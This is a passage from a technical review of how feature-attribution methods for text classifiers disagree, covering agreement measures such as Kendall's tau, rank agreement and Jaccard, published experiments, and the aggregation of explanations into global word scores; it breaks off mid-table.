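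Herbinger and colleagues tried this on hourly bicycle rentals with ten features. After three levels of splits, 3–4% of the disagreement between full and pure local effects remained, as did 11–16% of the disagreement due to correlated features. They report applications only to tabular data and note that smoothly varying effects may require many regions. Text classifiers would be harder, since an interaction can involve any of thousands of words and a split on one word does not affect most of the others.

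## Measures of agreement between two explanations

Researchers who compare two methods on hundreds of texts usually compute one similarity score for each pair of explanations and average the scores over the texts. The choice of similarity measure can affect the result more than the choice of methods. In *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, Burger, Walter and Le (2024) compared LIME explanations of two nearly identical descriptions of heartburn and found a similarity of 0.10 by one measure and 0.90 by another.

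Take the six-word review "Superb, moving film with great music" and three explanations of the same prediction:

| Word | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| moving | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| great | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| music | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| film | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| with | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Explanation B ranks words in the same order as explanation A, except that it reverses the three least important words. Explanation C instead reverses A's three most important words. Most people would call B nearly the same as A, but would call C a different explanation.

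### Correlation over all words

Kendall's tau is based on pairs of words. A pair is concordant if both explanations rank the same word higher, and discordant if they rank them in opposite orders. With $n_c$ concordant and $n_d$ discordant pairs among $n$ words,

$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Six words form 15 pairs. B reverses three of A's pairs and so does C, so tau is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6 for both. Spearman's correlation uses the difference $d_i$ between a word's two ranks:

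$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It also gives B and C the same value, 0.77. Both measures ignore the size of the scores, and neither gives the top of the ranking more weight than the bottom.

Pearson's correlation uses the scores $a_i$ and $b_i$ themselves, with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

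The coefficient $r$ is 0.998 for A and B and only 0.19 for A and C. Multiplying all of a method's scores by a positive constant leaves $r$ unchanged, so it can compare methods with different units. But one or two very large scores can determine the result.

### Measures for the top k words

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) presents six measures developed from interviews with data scientists. Four of them use only the $k$ words with the largest absolute scores. Let $T_A$ and $T_B$ be the sets of these words for explanations $A$ and $B$, $R$ a word's rank, and $S$ the sign of its score.

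$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{k}$$

$$\text{rank agreement} = \frac{|\{i \in T_A \cap T_B : R_A(i) = R_B(i)\}|}{k}$$

Sign agreement replaces the condition on ranks with $S_A(i) = S_B(i)$, and signed rank agreement requires both conditions. With $k = 3$, feature agreement is 1 for both B and C. Rank agreement is 1 for B but 1/3 for C, because only "moving" keeps its rank.

Rank agreement counts only words that have exactly the same rank in both explanations. If a method puts one new word at the top and leaves the rest in order, every other word moves down and rank agreement drops to 0, while feature agreement is still $(k-1)/k$. Krishna and colleagues therefore also tried less strict versions. One gives each shared word partial credit, $1 - |R_A(i) - R_B(i)|/k$, which raises C's score from 0.33 to 0.56. Another computes Spearman's correlation on the union of the two top-$k$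 sets, and gives C a score of −1.

The remaining two measures, Spearman's correlation and pairwise rank agreement, apply to any set of words the user selects. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of word pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Without ties, it equals $(\tau + 1)/2$ on the same words, so reporting it alongside Kendall's $\tau$ adds no information.

Two other measures are common. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared top-$k$ words by the number of words in either set. If $F$ is feature agreement, the index is $F/(2-F)$, so sharing half of the words gives 1/3. Rank-biased overlap combines the feature agreement $F_\ell$ at every depth $\ell$, with weights that decrease by a factor $p$ at each step. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use the form

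$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} p^{\ell-1} F_\ell + p^n, \qquad p = 1 - 1/n$$

### What random scores would get

The table compares the agreement within each of the two pairs of explanations with the average agreement between two random rankings. For the measures that use signs, this average is calculated with positive and negative scores equally likely.

| Measure | A and B | A and C | Random, in general | Random, $n=6$, $k=3$ | What it ignores |
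|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall, Spearman | 0.6, 0.77 | 0.6, 0.77 | 0 | 0 | size of scores, place in the ranking |
| Pearson | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | units, most changes among small scores |
| Feature agreement | 1 | 1 | $k/n$ | 0.50 | order, sign, words below $k$ |
| Rank agreement | 1 | 0.33 | $1/n$ | 0.17 | sign, how far a word moved |
| Sign agreement | 1 | 1 | $k/2n$ | 0.25 | order, words below $k$ |
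| Signed rank agreement | 1 | 0.33 | $1/2n$ | 0.08 | how far a word moved |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.50 | size of scores, place in the ranking |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.96 | 0.76 | depends on $p$ and $n$ | 0.67 | size of scores, sign |

A value of 0.5 can't be interpreted without knowing which measure produced it. Krishna and colleagues treat any value below 0.75 as non-trivial disagreement for all five measures that are fractions. That threshold is much harder to reach for signed rank agreement than for pairwise rank agreement, which is 0.5 by chance.

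Text length changes the chance level of the top-$k$ measures. With $k = 4$, two random explanations have an expected feature agreement of 0.4 on a 10-word text and 0.04 on a 100-word text, and agreement is always 1 when $k$ covers the whole text. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, call this sentence length bias. It also affects the scores in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026), which measures agreement by the Jaccard index of the top 20 tokens. Two random explanations would score about 0.11 on a 100-token abstract and 0.03 on a 300-token one.

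Tau varies less around zero by chance when texts are longer. Between two random rankings, its standard deviation is 0.16 for 20 words and 0.05 for 180 words. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, correlated attention weights with gradients on two sets of film reviews. For negative reviews, tau averaged 0.40 on texts of about 19 words and 0.37 on texts of about 179 words, but the correlation was statistically significant for 59% of the short texts and practically all of the long ones.

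### Near-zero scores and ties

Most words in a long review have scores near zero, and small errors are enough to reorder them. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) illustrates the problem with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One method scores the word "great" at 1.00 and another scores it at 0.80. From first to last, the scores of the other six words rise from 0.01 to 0.06 under one method and fall from 0.06 to 0.01 under the other. Tau is −0.43, while Pearson's correlation is 0.99. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) shows a real sentence for which six methods highlight roughly the same words, yet the average tau is 0.01.

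Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson's correlation, citing results from four datasets where it was consistently higher than tau. For one pair of methods on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, Pearson's correlation was 0.44 and tau was 0.24. For another pair, they were 0.71 and 0.42. These results are weaker evidence than the toy example, because tau is normally the smaller of the two. For normally distributed scores, a Pearson correlation of 0.44 corresponds to a tau of 0.29, and 0.71 to 0.50, so most of the gap comes from the different scales of the two measures.

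Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words may add noise to tau, but replied that this noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out. That correlation was considerably higher than either method's correlation with attention. This difference supports their ranking of the pairs of methods, but it doesn't make the absolute values of tau easier to interpret.

Ties are common because LIME can leave most words without a score. Suppose that LIME ranks "superb", "moving" and "great" as A does and gives the other three words zero. Twelve pairs are concordant and three are tied, so the formula above gives 0.8. The tie-corrected version,

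$$\tau_b = \frac{n_c - n_d}{\sqrt{(n_0 - t_A)(n_0 - t_B)}}$$

where $n_0$ is the number of pairs and $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the numbers tied in each explanation, gives 0.89. Software that breaks ties by position in the text can return anything from 0.6 to 1. *MCIR* (2026) uses the corrected version, and notes that top-$k$ agreement can be high while agreement on the complete ranking is low because of ties or reordering further down.

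### Signs, word pieces and punctuation

Ranking words by absolute instead of signed scores can reverse the measured agreement between two explanations. For the toy review "Funny, charming, overlong", leave-one-out gave the words scores of 0, 0 and −0.3, and the Shapley values were 0.5, 0.5 and −0.3. With signed scores, both methods rank "funny" and "charming" above "overlong", and $\tau_b$ and Pearson's correlation are both 1. With absolute scores, leave-one-out ranks "overlong" first and the Shapley values rank it last, so both correlations are −1.

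Published work uses both absolute and signed scores to rank tokens. Krishna and colleagues rank by absolute score, as does *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), while Kamp and colleagues select the tokens with the highest signed scores. Sometimes there is little choice. For example, attention weights cannot be negative, so Jain and Wallace compared them with absolute gradients.

Agreement also depends on whether tokens or words are compared. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) gives an example in which methods highlight different pieces of "unloading", which the tokenizer splits into "un" and "loading". The methods disagree on the token but agree on the word. The rule for combining token scores into a word score can also change the ranking. A word with three pieces scoring 0.1 each outranks a word scoring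 0.2 if the rule sums the pieces, but not if it takes the largest.

In the 2024 paper, punctuation made up about 10% of the top four tokens for integrated gradients and gradient × input, and less for LIME, SHAP and plain gradients. If one method selects a full stop and the other never does, their feature agreement at $k = 4$ cannot exceed 0.75. Dropping punctuation before ranking removes this limit but may discard information. Kamp and colleagues suspect that a high score on a full stop sometimes marks the approximate location of an important phrase. Special tokens are a greater risk for Pearson's correlation. If two methods both give the end marker a very large score, the correlation can approach 1 however they score the words.

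### Choosing k for each text

A fixed $k$ can include one token and exclude another with nearly the same score, or include tokens that hardly matter. Kamp and colleagues (2023) instead treat the scores along a text as a curve and select its peaks, which are the tokens that score higher than both neighbours and above the text's mean. $k$ then varies by text and method.

In explanation A, the mean is 0.16 and the rule selects only "superb", counting the start of the text as a lower neighbour. "Great" is a peak but scores below the mean. "Moving" has the second-highest score but is next to "superb", and the rule treats neighbouring high scores as one signal.

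To compare the selections, they define the relevance of a token as the share of methods that select it. Agreement@k is the average relevance of all tokens that at least one method selects. For two methods with Jaccard index $J$,

$$\text{agreement@}k = \frac{1+J}{2}$$

so explanations with no selected token in common still get 0.5.

One study tested six methods on DistilBERT, trained on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Annotators had marked an average of 4 words per pair. The peak rule selected between 4.5 tokens on average for a version of SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients. Compared with a fixed $k = 4$, the rule raised the agreement of integrated gradients and gradient × input with other methods, but by no more than 0.02 for any pair. The gains were larger against smaller fixed values of $k$ and disappeared above $k = 5$.

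Even these gains may be due to chance, since selecting more tokens makes overlap more likely. In the 2024 paper, Kamp and colleagues created a random baseline by shuffling each method's scores within every text. For integrated gradients this baseline was 0.60, above its agreement with every other method (0.58–0.59). Negative scores had lowered the mean used as the threshold, so too many tokens were selected. When they used the mean of only the positive scores, the average $k$ fell to about 3.5 and no method scored below its baseline. Integrated gradients and gradient × input still reached only 0.55–0.58, against a baseline of 0.55, while LIME and SHAP agreed at 0.81. The new threshold made the comparison fairer but revealed little additional agreement.

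The shuffled baselines also weaken another result from 2024. Counting whole phrases instead of tokens raised average agreement from 0.61 to 0.69. Kamp and colleagues compared these values with chance levels of 0.54 and 0.57, but they had calculated those levels for $k = 4$, and the original peak rule selected more tokens than that. The shuffled baselines for the peak rule average about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases, so agreement exceeds the baseline by 0.03 in both cases.

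### What a paper needs to report

Two papers' agreement figures are comparable only if readers can check that they measure the same thing. This requires at least the following:

1. **The formula, including the treatment of ties.** A name is not enough. The formula that Burger and colleagues call Kendall's tau counts the positions at which two lists have different words, which is closer to rank agreement. They replaced words in texts until the similarity of the LIME explanations fell below 50%. By this formula they succeeded every time, but by a weighted Jaccard index in at most 2% of cases.
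2. **The scores compared.** Readers need to know whether they are signed or absolute, and which class and output they explain.
3. **The units.** This covers the rule for merging word pieces and the treatment of punctuation and special tokens.
4. **The value of $k$ and the lengths of the texts.** If $k$ varies, its average for each method is also necessary.
5. **A random baseline from the same texts.** Shuffling each method's scores within a text preserves their distribution. With a fixed $k$ it also preserves the number of tokens selected, but the peak rule can select a different number after a shuffle, because it depends on neighbouring scores.
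6. **Each method's agreement with itself.** Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on tabular data with the model and input fixed, and in one credit decision the two runs had none of their top three features in common. Low agreement between two methods means little if either one varies this much between runs.

Some published averages can be converted from one measure to another. An average agreement@k of 0.61 corresponds to an average Jaccard index of 0.22, because the relation is linear. Average feature agreement generally cannot be recovered from an average Jaccard index, because that relation is nonlinear. If one paper includes the raw scores for every token, anyone can calculate the measure the other paper used.

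## Experiments comparing explanations one text at a time

In 2019, Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights explain a text classifier's predictions. They reasoned that if the weights show which words mattered, the weights should correlate with gradients and leave-one-out scores for the same predictions. Most later experiments used the same design, in which researchers train a classifier, explain the same texts with several methods, compute one similarity score per text and average the scores. Researchers also compared the attribution methods with each other, and on some classifiers these methods agreed with each other no better than attention had agreed with them.

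### Attention against gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace trained a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word position. An attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and the model classifies the text from that average. On seven two-class datasets, the mean tau for each dataset and class ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention weights and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention weights and leave-one-out scores.

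The low correlation was at least partly due to the BiLSTM encoder. When Jain and Wallace replaced it with an encoder that processes each word separately, tau between attention and gradients rose to 0.65–0.81 on the same datasets. In a BiLSTM, the hidden state at "great" also carries information from the surrounding words, so a large attention weight at that position doesn't necessarily mean that the network relied on "great".

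They also changed the attention weights of trained classifiers without changing anything else. For each text, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but moved the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 with both. Many other texts gave similar results. The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. In positive cases, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words reliably indicate the diagnosis.

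Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this experiment detaches the weights from the parameters that compute them and treats each weight as free to vary, so the network might never produce the alternative weights by itself. Jain and Wallace had conceded that such weights may be unlikely. The objection does not affect the correlations.

Neely and colleagues gave a different reason for caution about the correlations. They trained the same kind of BiLSTM with uniform attention, which gives every position the same weight, and accuracy hardly changed. On the IMDb film reviews it was 87.4% with uniform weights and 87.2% with learned ones, and the largest gap across five datasets was 0.8 percentage points. When learned weights barely affect accuracy, training does little to make them track importance.

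*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) also reports that purely attention-based methods did notably worse on text classifiers than SHAP and gradient methods. In a preliminary look at selected sentences, raw attention weights correlated only weakly and inconsistently with Shapley interaction values, which measure the joint effects of words.

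### Five attribution methods on two networks

Neely and colleagues tested whether the explanation methods that had been used as the standard for judging attention agree with each other. They trained a BiLSTM and DistilBERT on two sets of film reviews, IMDb and SST-2, whose texts are shorter, and on three sets of sentence pairs. The classifier decides whether one sentence implies the other in MNLI and SNLI, and whether two questions are duplicates in Quora. They trained three copies of each network with different random seeds and explained 500 test texts per copy with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. They also included attention, using the raw weights for the BiLSTM and attention rollout for DistilBERT.

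The mean tau among the five attribution methods was 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. These averages leave out two pairs in which one method builds on the other: integrated gradients with Grad-SHAP, and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP. Without ties, a tau of 0.43 means that two methods put 71% of word pairs in the same order, and 0.11 means 55%, when chance alone gives 50%. Averaging their results for each dataset gives the following values of tau:

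| Dataset | BiLSTM, among attribution methods | BiLSTM, attention with the five methods | DistilBERT, among attribution methods | DistilBERT, attention with the five methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| SST-2 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| MNLI | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| SNLI | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Quora | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| All five | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

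The two networks differ most on the film reviews. On IMDb, tau between LIME and integrated gradients falls from 0.65 for the BiLSTM to 0.11 for DistilBERT. On SST-2, tau between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT falls from 0.87 to 0.05. The two networks are about equally accurate on these datasets, so a badly trained classifier can't be the reason. Neely and colleagues obtained similar results with Spearman's and Pearson's correlations, so the choice of tau isn't the reason either.

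Some of the fall in agreement may be numerical error. Grad-SHAP averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the text, so with the same baseline it should approach integrated gradients as the number of points grows. Tau between the two was 0.65 to 0.97 for the BiLSTM but only 0.39 to 0.55 for DistilBERT. Since two nearly identical procedures agree this poorly, a tau of 0.11 between unrelated methods can't be entirely due to their different definitions. Rerunning each method with more samples would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

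The BiLSTM results are also hard to reproduce. Jukić and colleagues used the same two architectures and found a tau of 0.28 between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT for the BiLSTM on IMDb, where Neely and colleagues had found 0.73. For DistilBERT the two values were close, at 0.13 and 0.14. The teams used different pretrained word embeddings and numbers of test texts, and either could have affected the results. Agreement was lower for DistilBERT in both experiments, but how much lower depends heavily on the setup.

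### What data scientists count as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues began with people who use explanations at work. They interviewed 25 data scientists from three technology and financial companies in the United States, whom they had recruited through groups and mailing lists on explainable machine learning. Of the 25, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 said that they had often run into disagreement. Asked what counts as disagreement, they mentioned:

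- different top features (21 people)
- opposite signs for a top feature (19)
- a different order among the top features (18)
- a different order for particular features of interest, such as salary and credit score (16)

Almost all of them (24) considered the raw scores of different methods not directly comparable.

For text, Krishna and colleagues trained an LSTM to 91% accuracy on AG News, a dataset of news items on four topics. They explained all 7,600 test items with LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing significantly, which makes sampling noise a smaller concern. With $k = 11$, about a quarter of the average text, rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

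They describe this as severe disagreement. A value just under 0.1 is poor for someone who wants identical rankings, but it is still several times the chance level. In a text of 44 words, two random rankings would have a rank agreement of about 0.02 and a signed rank agreement of about 0.01. Feature agreement, a less strict measure, reached 0.61 between plain gradients and gradient × input, compared with a chance level of 0.25.

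Krishna and colleagues found more disagreement between explanation methods on text than on tabular data. For the top-$k$ measures, chance accounts for part of this difference. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with scores for their risk of reoffending, they compared the top five of only seven features, and two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average.

Which methods agree best also varies between experiments. In Krishna and colleagues' experiment on AG News, gradient-based methods generally agreed better with each other than with LIME or Kernel SHAP, and Kernel SHAP had a lower average correlation with the other methods (0.11) than LIME did (0.27). In 2023, Kamp and colleagues tested DistilBERT on sentence pairs and found that LIME and SHAP agreed best, while every pair of methods that included integrated gradients or gradient × input was in the group with the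 lowest agreement. The two experiments used different classifiers and tasks, and only Krishna and colleagues ignored the sign of the scores when ranking words.

### How practitioners choose between conflicting explanations

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. The explanations were for a neural network trained on COMPAS, not a text classifier, because the dataset's seven features are easy to take in at a glance. Each participant saw five pairs, selected for high disagreement. In 68% of the answers, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

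Participants who saw any disagreement then said which explanation they would rely on. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends". Otherwise, they chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient × input in 7% of those that involved it. None of their three main reasons requires evidence that the explanation is faithful to the network. In 33% of cases they cited the theory behind a method or how recently its paper had appeared, in 32% they said the explanation matched their intuition, and in 23% they considered LIME and SHAP better suited to tabular data.

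Fourteen of the 25 participants said that they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. Seven of them relied on rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear way to decide. Only two proposed a measure such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% use ad hoc heuristics or are unsure what to do, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people, not to all 25 participants.

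### Varying the classifier as well as the method

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) varied both the classifier and the explanation method. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up one coefficient per word; XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees; an LSTM with attention; and BERT. The texts were Yelp reviews, SST sentences and hotel reviews that were either genuine or written to deceive. For each classifier, they compared LIME and SHAP with a built-in measure: the SVM's coefficients, how much each word improved XGBoost's trees, or attention weights. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index of the top $k$ words.

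When they compared methods on the same classifier, agreement was generally lowest for the LSTM and BERT. They often found LIME and SHAP no more similar to each other than either was to the built-in measure, though they had expected otherwise because both methods divide a prediction into a sum of word scores. Most pairs of methods agreed more than random selections of words did, although agreement for BERT was close to the random level on the hotel reviews.

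They had also expected more agreement for small $k$ but did not consistently find it. Even the most important word often differed between methods. The disagreement on neural classifiers therefore can't all come from random reordering of unimportant words, which is the usual complaint about tau.

Lai and colleagues also held the explanation method constant and compared classifiers. With every method, the SVM and XGBoost shared more top words with each other than with the neural networks. The classifiers' top words overlapped more under LIME than under the built-in measures. They attribute this to LIME using only the classifiers' outputs, which are similar for classifiers of similar accuracy even when the internal computations differ.

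Two classifiers that gave a text the same label did not always share more top words than two that disagreed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports a similar result on tabular data for pairs of models with identical predictions. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of the pairs differed in at least one of the top three features, and 8.0% had none in common. Similar predictions thus do not justify using one model's explanation for another.

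Differences in how LIME and SHAP were applied to each classifier weaken the comparison between classifiers. The SVM returned only a class, so Lai and colleagues gave LIME a probability of 0.999 or 0.001 for each altered text. LIME therefore explained a yes-or-no decision for the SVM but a graded probability for the neural networks, and this difference in output alone can reverse a ranking. The SHAP explanations came from three different programs, one each for linear models, trees and neural networks.

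### Changing the classifier to raise agreement

Jukić and colleagues tried to find a cause of disagreement by intervening on it. They suspected that the hidden states of a network become too similar, so that each one represents the whole text more than its own word. To counteract this, they added one of two penalties during training. The conicity penalty is the average cosine similarity between the hidden states and their mean. The tying penalty keeps each hidden state $h_t$ close to the embedding $e_t$ of its own word:

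$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert_2^2$$

They compared DeepLIFT, Deep-SHAP, integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP on the SST and IMDb film reviews, on SUBJ, where the classes are subjective and objective sentences, and on TREC, where they are questions about people and about other entities. The mean tau over all pairs of methods was as follows:

| Dataset | BiLSTM, no penalty | BiLSTM, conicity | BiLSTM, tying | DistilBERT, no penalty | DistilBERT, conicity | DistilBERT, tying |
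|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| SST | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| TREC | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| IMDb | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Tying raised agreement in all eight cases and lowered F1, a measure of classification performance, by at most three points. Conicity lowered tau for the BiLSTM on SUBJ and had practically no effect for DistilBERT on SST and TREC, although Jukić and colleagues say that both penalties help consistently. One of the six pairs, DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP, also inflates the BiLSTM averages somewhat, because its tau was 1.0 on every dataset. Without that pair, the average on IMDb before any penalty drops from 0.47 to 0.36.

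The effect of tying fits the theory that disagreement comes from interactions between words. A classifier whose hidden states stay close to single words is less able to model interactions, and many methods give the same ranking when a classifier simply adds up a score for each word. Jain and Wallace's results for an encoder without recurrence also fit the theory. But tying changes the classifier, so higher agreement on the new one doesn't show which explanations of the old one were faithful.

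Jukić and colleagues also checked which texts the explanation methods disagreed on most. They recorded whether the classifier labelled each text correctly after each of five training epochs (passes through the training data). The methods agreed less on texts it got right every time ("easy" texts) than on texts it got right two or three times ("ambiguous" texts). On SST, the mean Pearson correlation was 0.24 for the easy texts and 0.36 for the ambiguous ones.

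Their explanation is that an easy text contains many words that would each be enough for the prediction, such as "superb" and "brilliant" in the three-word example, so small changes to the text have little effect. If this is right, methods disagree most on the texts where the classifier is most reliable, and averages over a test set depend on how many easy texts it contains.

### Preferences for certain kinds of words

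In 2024, Kamp and colleagues looked for linguistic patterns in how explanation methods disagree. They took the top four tokens from each of six methods for DistilBERT on e-SNLI and compared the shares of stop words, punctuation and parts of speech. LIME, SHAP and plain gradients selected similar mixtures of tokens, which also resembled the words that human annotators had marked. Gradient × input and two versions of integrated gradients selected different mixtures. Of 36 statistical comparisons between the first three methods and the other three, 25 showed a significant difference, while no comparison within either group did.

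Explanation methods can select different words from the same phrase, most clearly in short noun phrases. Kamp and colleagues collected 1,963 phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships", in which LIME, SHAP, plain gradients and gradient × input had each selected at least one word. Plain gradients selected the noun in 1,951 of them, and gradient × input selected the determiner in 899 of those. A token-based measure counts those 899 cases as disagreement.

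Whether such a difference matters depends on the task. A reader who wants to know which objects a classifier compared may not care whether the highlight falls on "the" or "ships". In a sentiment task, selecting "film" instead of "dull" from "a dull film" would be a serious difference. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for phrases may not apply to other tasks. Even on e-SNLI, counting phrases instead of tokens barely increased agreement relative to shuffled scores, so differences within phrases account for only a small part of the disagreement.

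The word-class preferences also describe the disagreement more than they explain it, because methods that select the same words necessarily select the same classes of words. Kamp and colleagues do argue that the preference for punctuation comes from the methods. Nearly every e-SNLI text has two sentences that end in full stops, so a full stop can't help the classifier choose the right label. Their argument isn't conclusive, because a transformer can collect information about a whole sentence at the position of its full stop. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) extends the search for such preferences to individual words and their positions.

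### Whether low agreement counts against a method

Researchers draw different conclusions from these results. Jukić and colleagues argue that a trained model can have only one importance ranking for a given decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful. Kamp and colleagues make the weaker claim that the majority of methods is more likely to be faithful than an outlier. They reason from reproducibility in science, where a finding is more likely to be correct if different methods confirm it. They therefore suspect that gradient × input and integrated gradients were among the less faithful methods in their experiment.

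Neely and colleagues reject agreement between rankings as a test of faithfulness because they think many rankings may be equally faithful. Without a known correct ranking, a correlation shows only that two rankings are similar.

Even the three-word classifier has no single correct ranking. Leave-one-out ranks "short" first and the Shapley values rank it last, and both are exact. Plain gradients and Kernel SHAP also compute different quantities, so low agreement between them doesn't show that either method is wrong. Sarpong and Commey go further and say that agreement between the two would be strange, which is too strong because they can give the same ranking for a classifier without interactions.

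In practice, the majority argument would favour attention on one network and count against it on another. Suppose that each method's score is its average tau with all methods except its own close relative. In the DistilBERT experiment of Neely and colleagues, attention rollout scores highest, at 0.17, followed by DeepLIFT at 0.13. For the BiLSTM, attention comes last. The argument would also favour rollout even though it gives the same scores whichever class the user wants to explain. These differences are small, and the result also depends on which methods the researcher includes, because adding close relatives of a method raises its average. Kamp and colleagues concede that a representative selection is hard to assemble.

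Neely and colleagues are right that several rankings can be faithful, but their results do not show that several of the rankings they compared were. Low agreement is equally consistent with one good method and four bad ones. Their argument also does not apply to two estimates of the same quantity. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both aim to approximate Shapley values, which are unique for a given output, baseline and treatment of absent words. On IMDb, tau between the two methods was 0.70 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. Neely and colleagues are too lenient in concluding only that the two are not interchangeable, because at least one must be inaccurate on DistilBERT, if only for the many words with small scores.

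Herbinger and colleagues avoid this confusion by defining disagreement as only those differences that come from how explanations mask features or treat interactions, which excludes approximation errors. Agreement is then a useful check on the computation when two methods estimate the same quantity. If they estimate different quantities, judging their faithfulness requires evidence beyond the comparison.

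Neely and colleagues recommended diagnostic tests as the source of that evidence in 2021, but in 2022 they recommended trying several methods and checking which explanations match human intuition for the task, possibly together with such tests. The later advice is worse, because a match with intuition measures plausibility, and the practitioners in Krishna and colleagues' study were already choosing explanations that way.

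## Turning per-text scores into global word scores

A developer who wants to know which words a classifier relies on in general can't read thousands of explanations. The usual shortcut is to combine each word's attribution scores from many texts into one global score and rank the vocabulary by it. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten machine-learning developers, and all ten used such global scores somewhere in their work.

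The calculation has four steps: choosing the texts, grouping the word forms, splitting the scores by class, and combining them with an aggregation function. Each step can change which words rank highest, even if every attribution score stays the same. The choice of aggregation function can also change how well two explanation methods agree and which words appear in an extracted rule.

### Texts, word forms and classes

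A global word score describes the classifier's behaviour only on the texts used to compute it. According to Okeson and colleagues, common software averages over the training data. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, used a separate test set. Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, retrained their web-text classifier on several random splits of the data, aggregated integrated gradients over the runs and filtered out spurious keywords.

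Grouping starts with merging word pieces. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) sums their SHAP values, while *DocXEval* (2026) divides the sum by the number of pieces, so that a word doesn't gain importance just because the tokenizer splits it.

The next choice is whether to group inflected forms under their dictionary form, or lemma. One top-ten list in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) contains "love", "loves" and "loved" as separate entries. Grouping them would make room for two more words, but it could hide a difference between them, for example if "loved" often occurs in complaints such as "I would have loved it if it worked".

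Most methods other than LIME score each occurrence of a word separately, so repeated words also need a rule for reducing their scores to one per text. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2022) keeps only the score with the largest absolute value for each word in a text.

Splitting by class normally means grouping texts by their predicted class. When there are only two classes, a word's score against one is also a score for the other, but with 20 classes, an explanation of the predicted class gives little information about the other 19. Pooling all the texts then mixes scores that measure evidence for different classes.

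### Sums, averages and weights

Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be a word's nonzero attribution scores in the chosen texts, and let $T_j$ be the sum of the absolute scores of all words in the text that $a_j$ comes from. The main aggregation functions for such scores are:

| Function | Formula | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_j a_j$ | opposite signs cancel |
| Absolute sum | $\sum_j \lvert a_j \rvert$ | favours frequent words |
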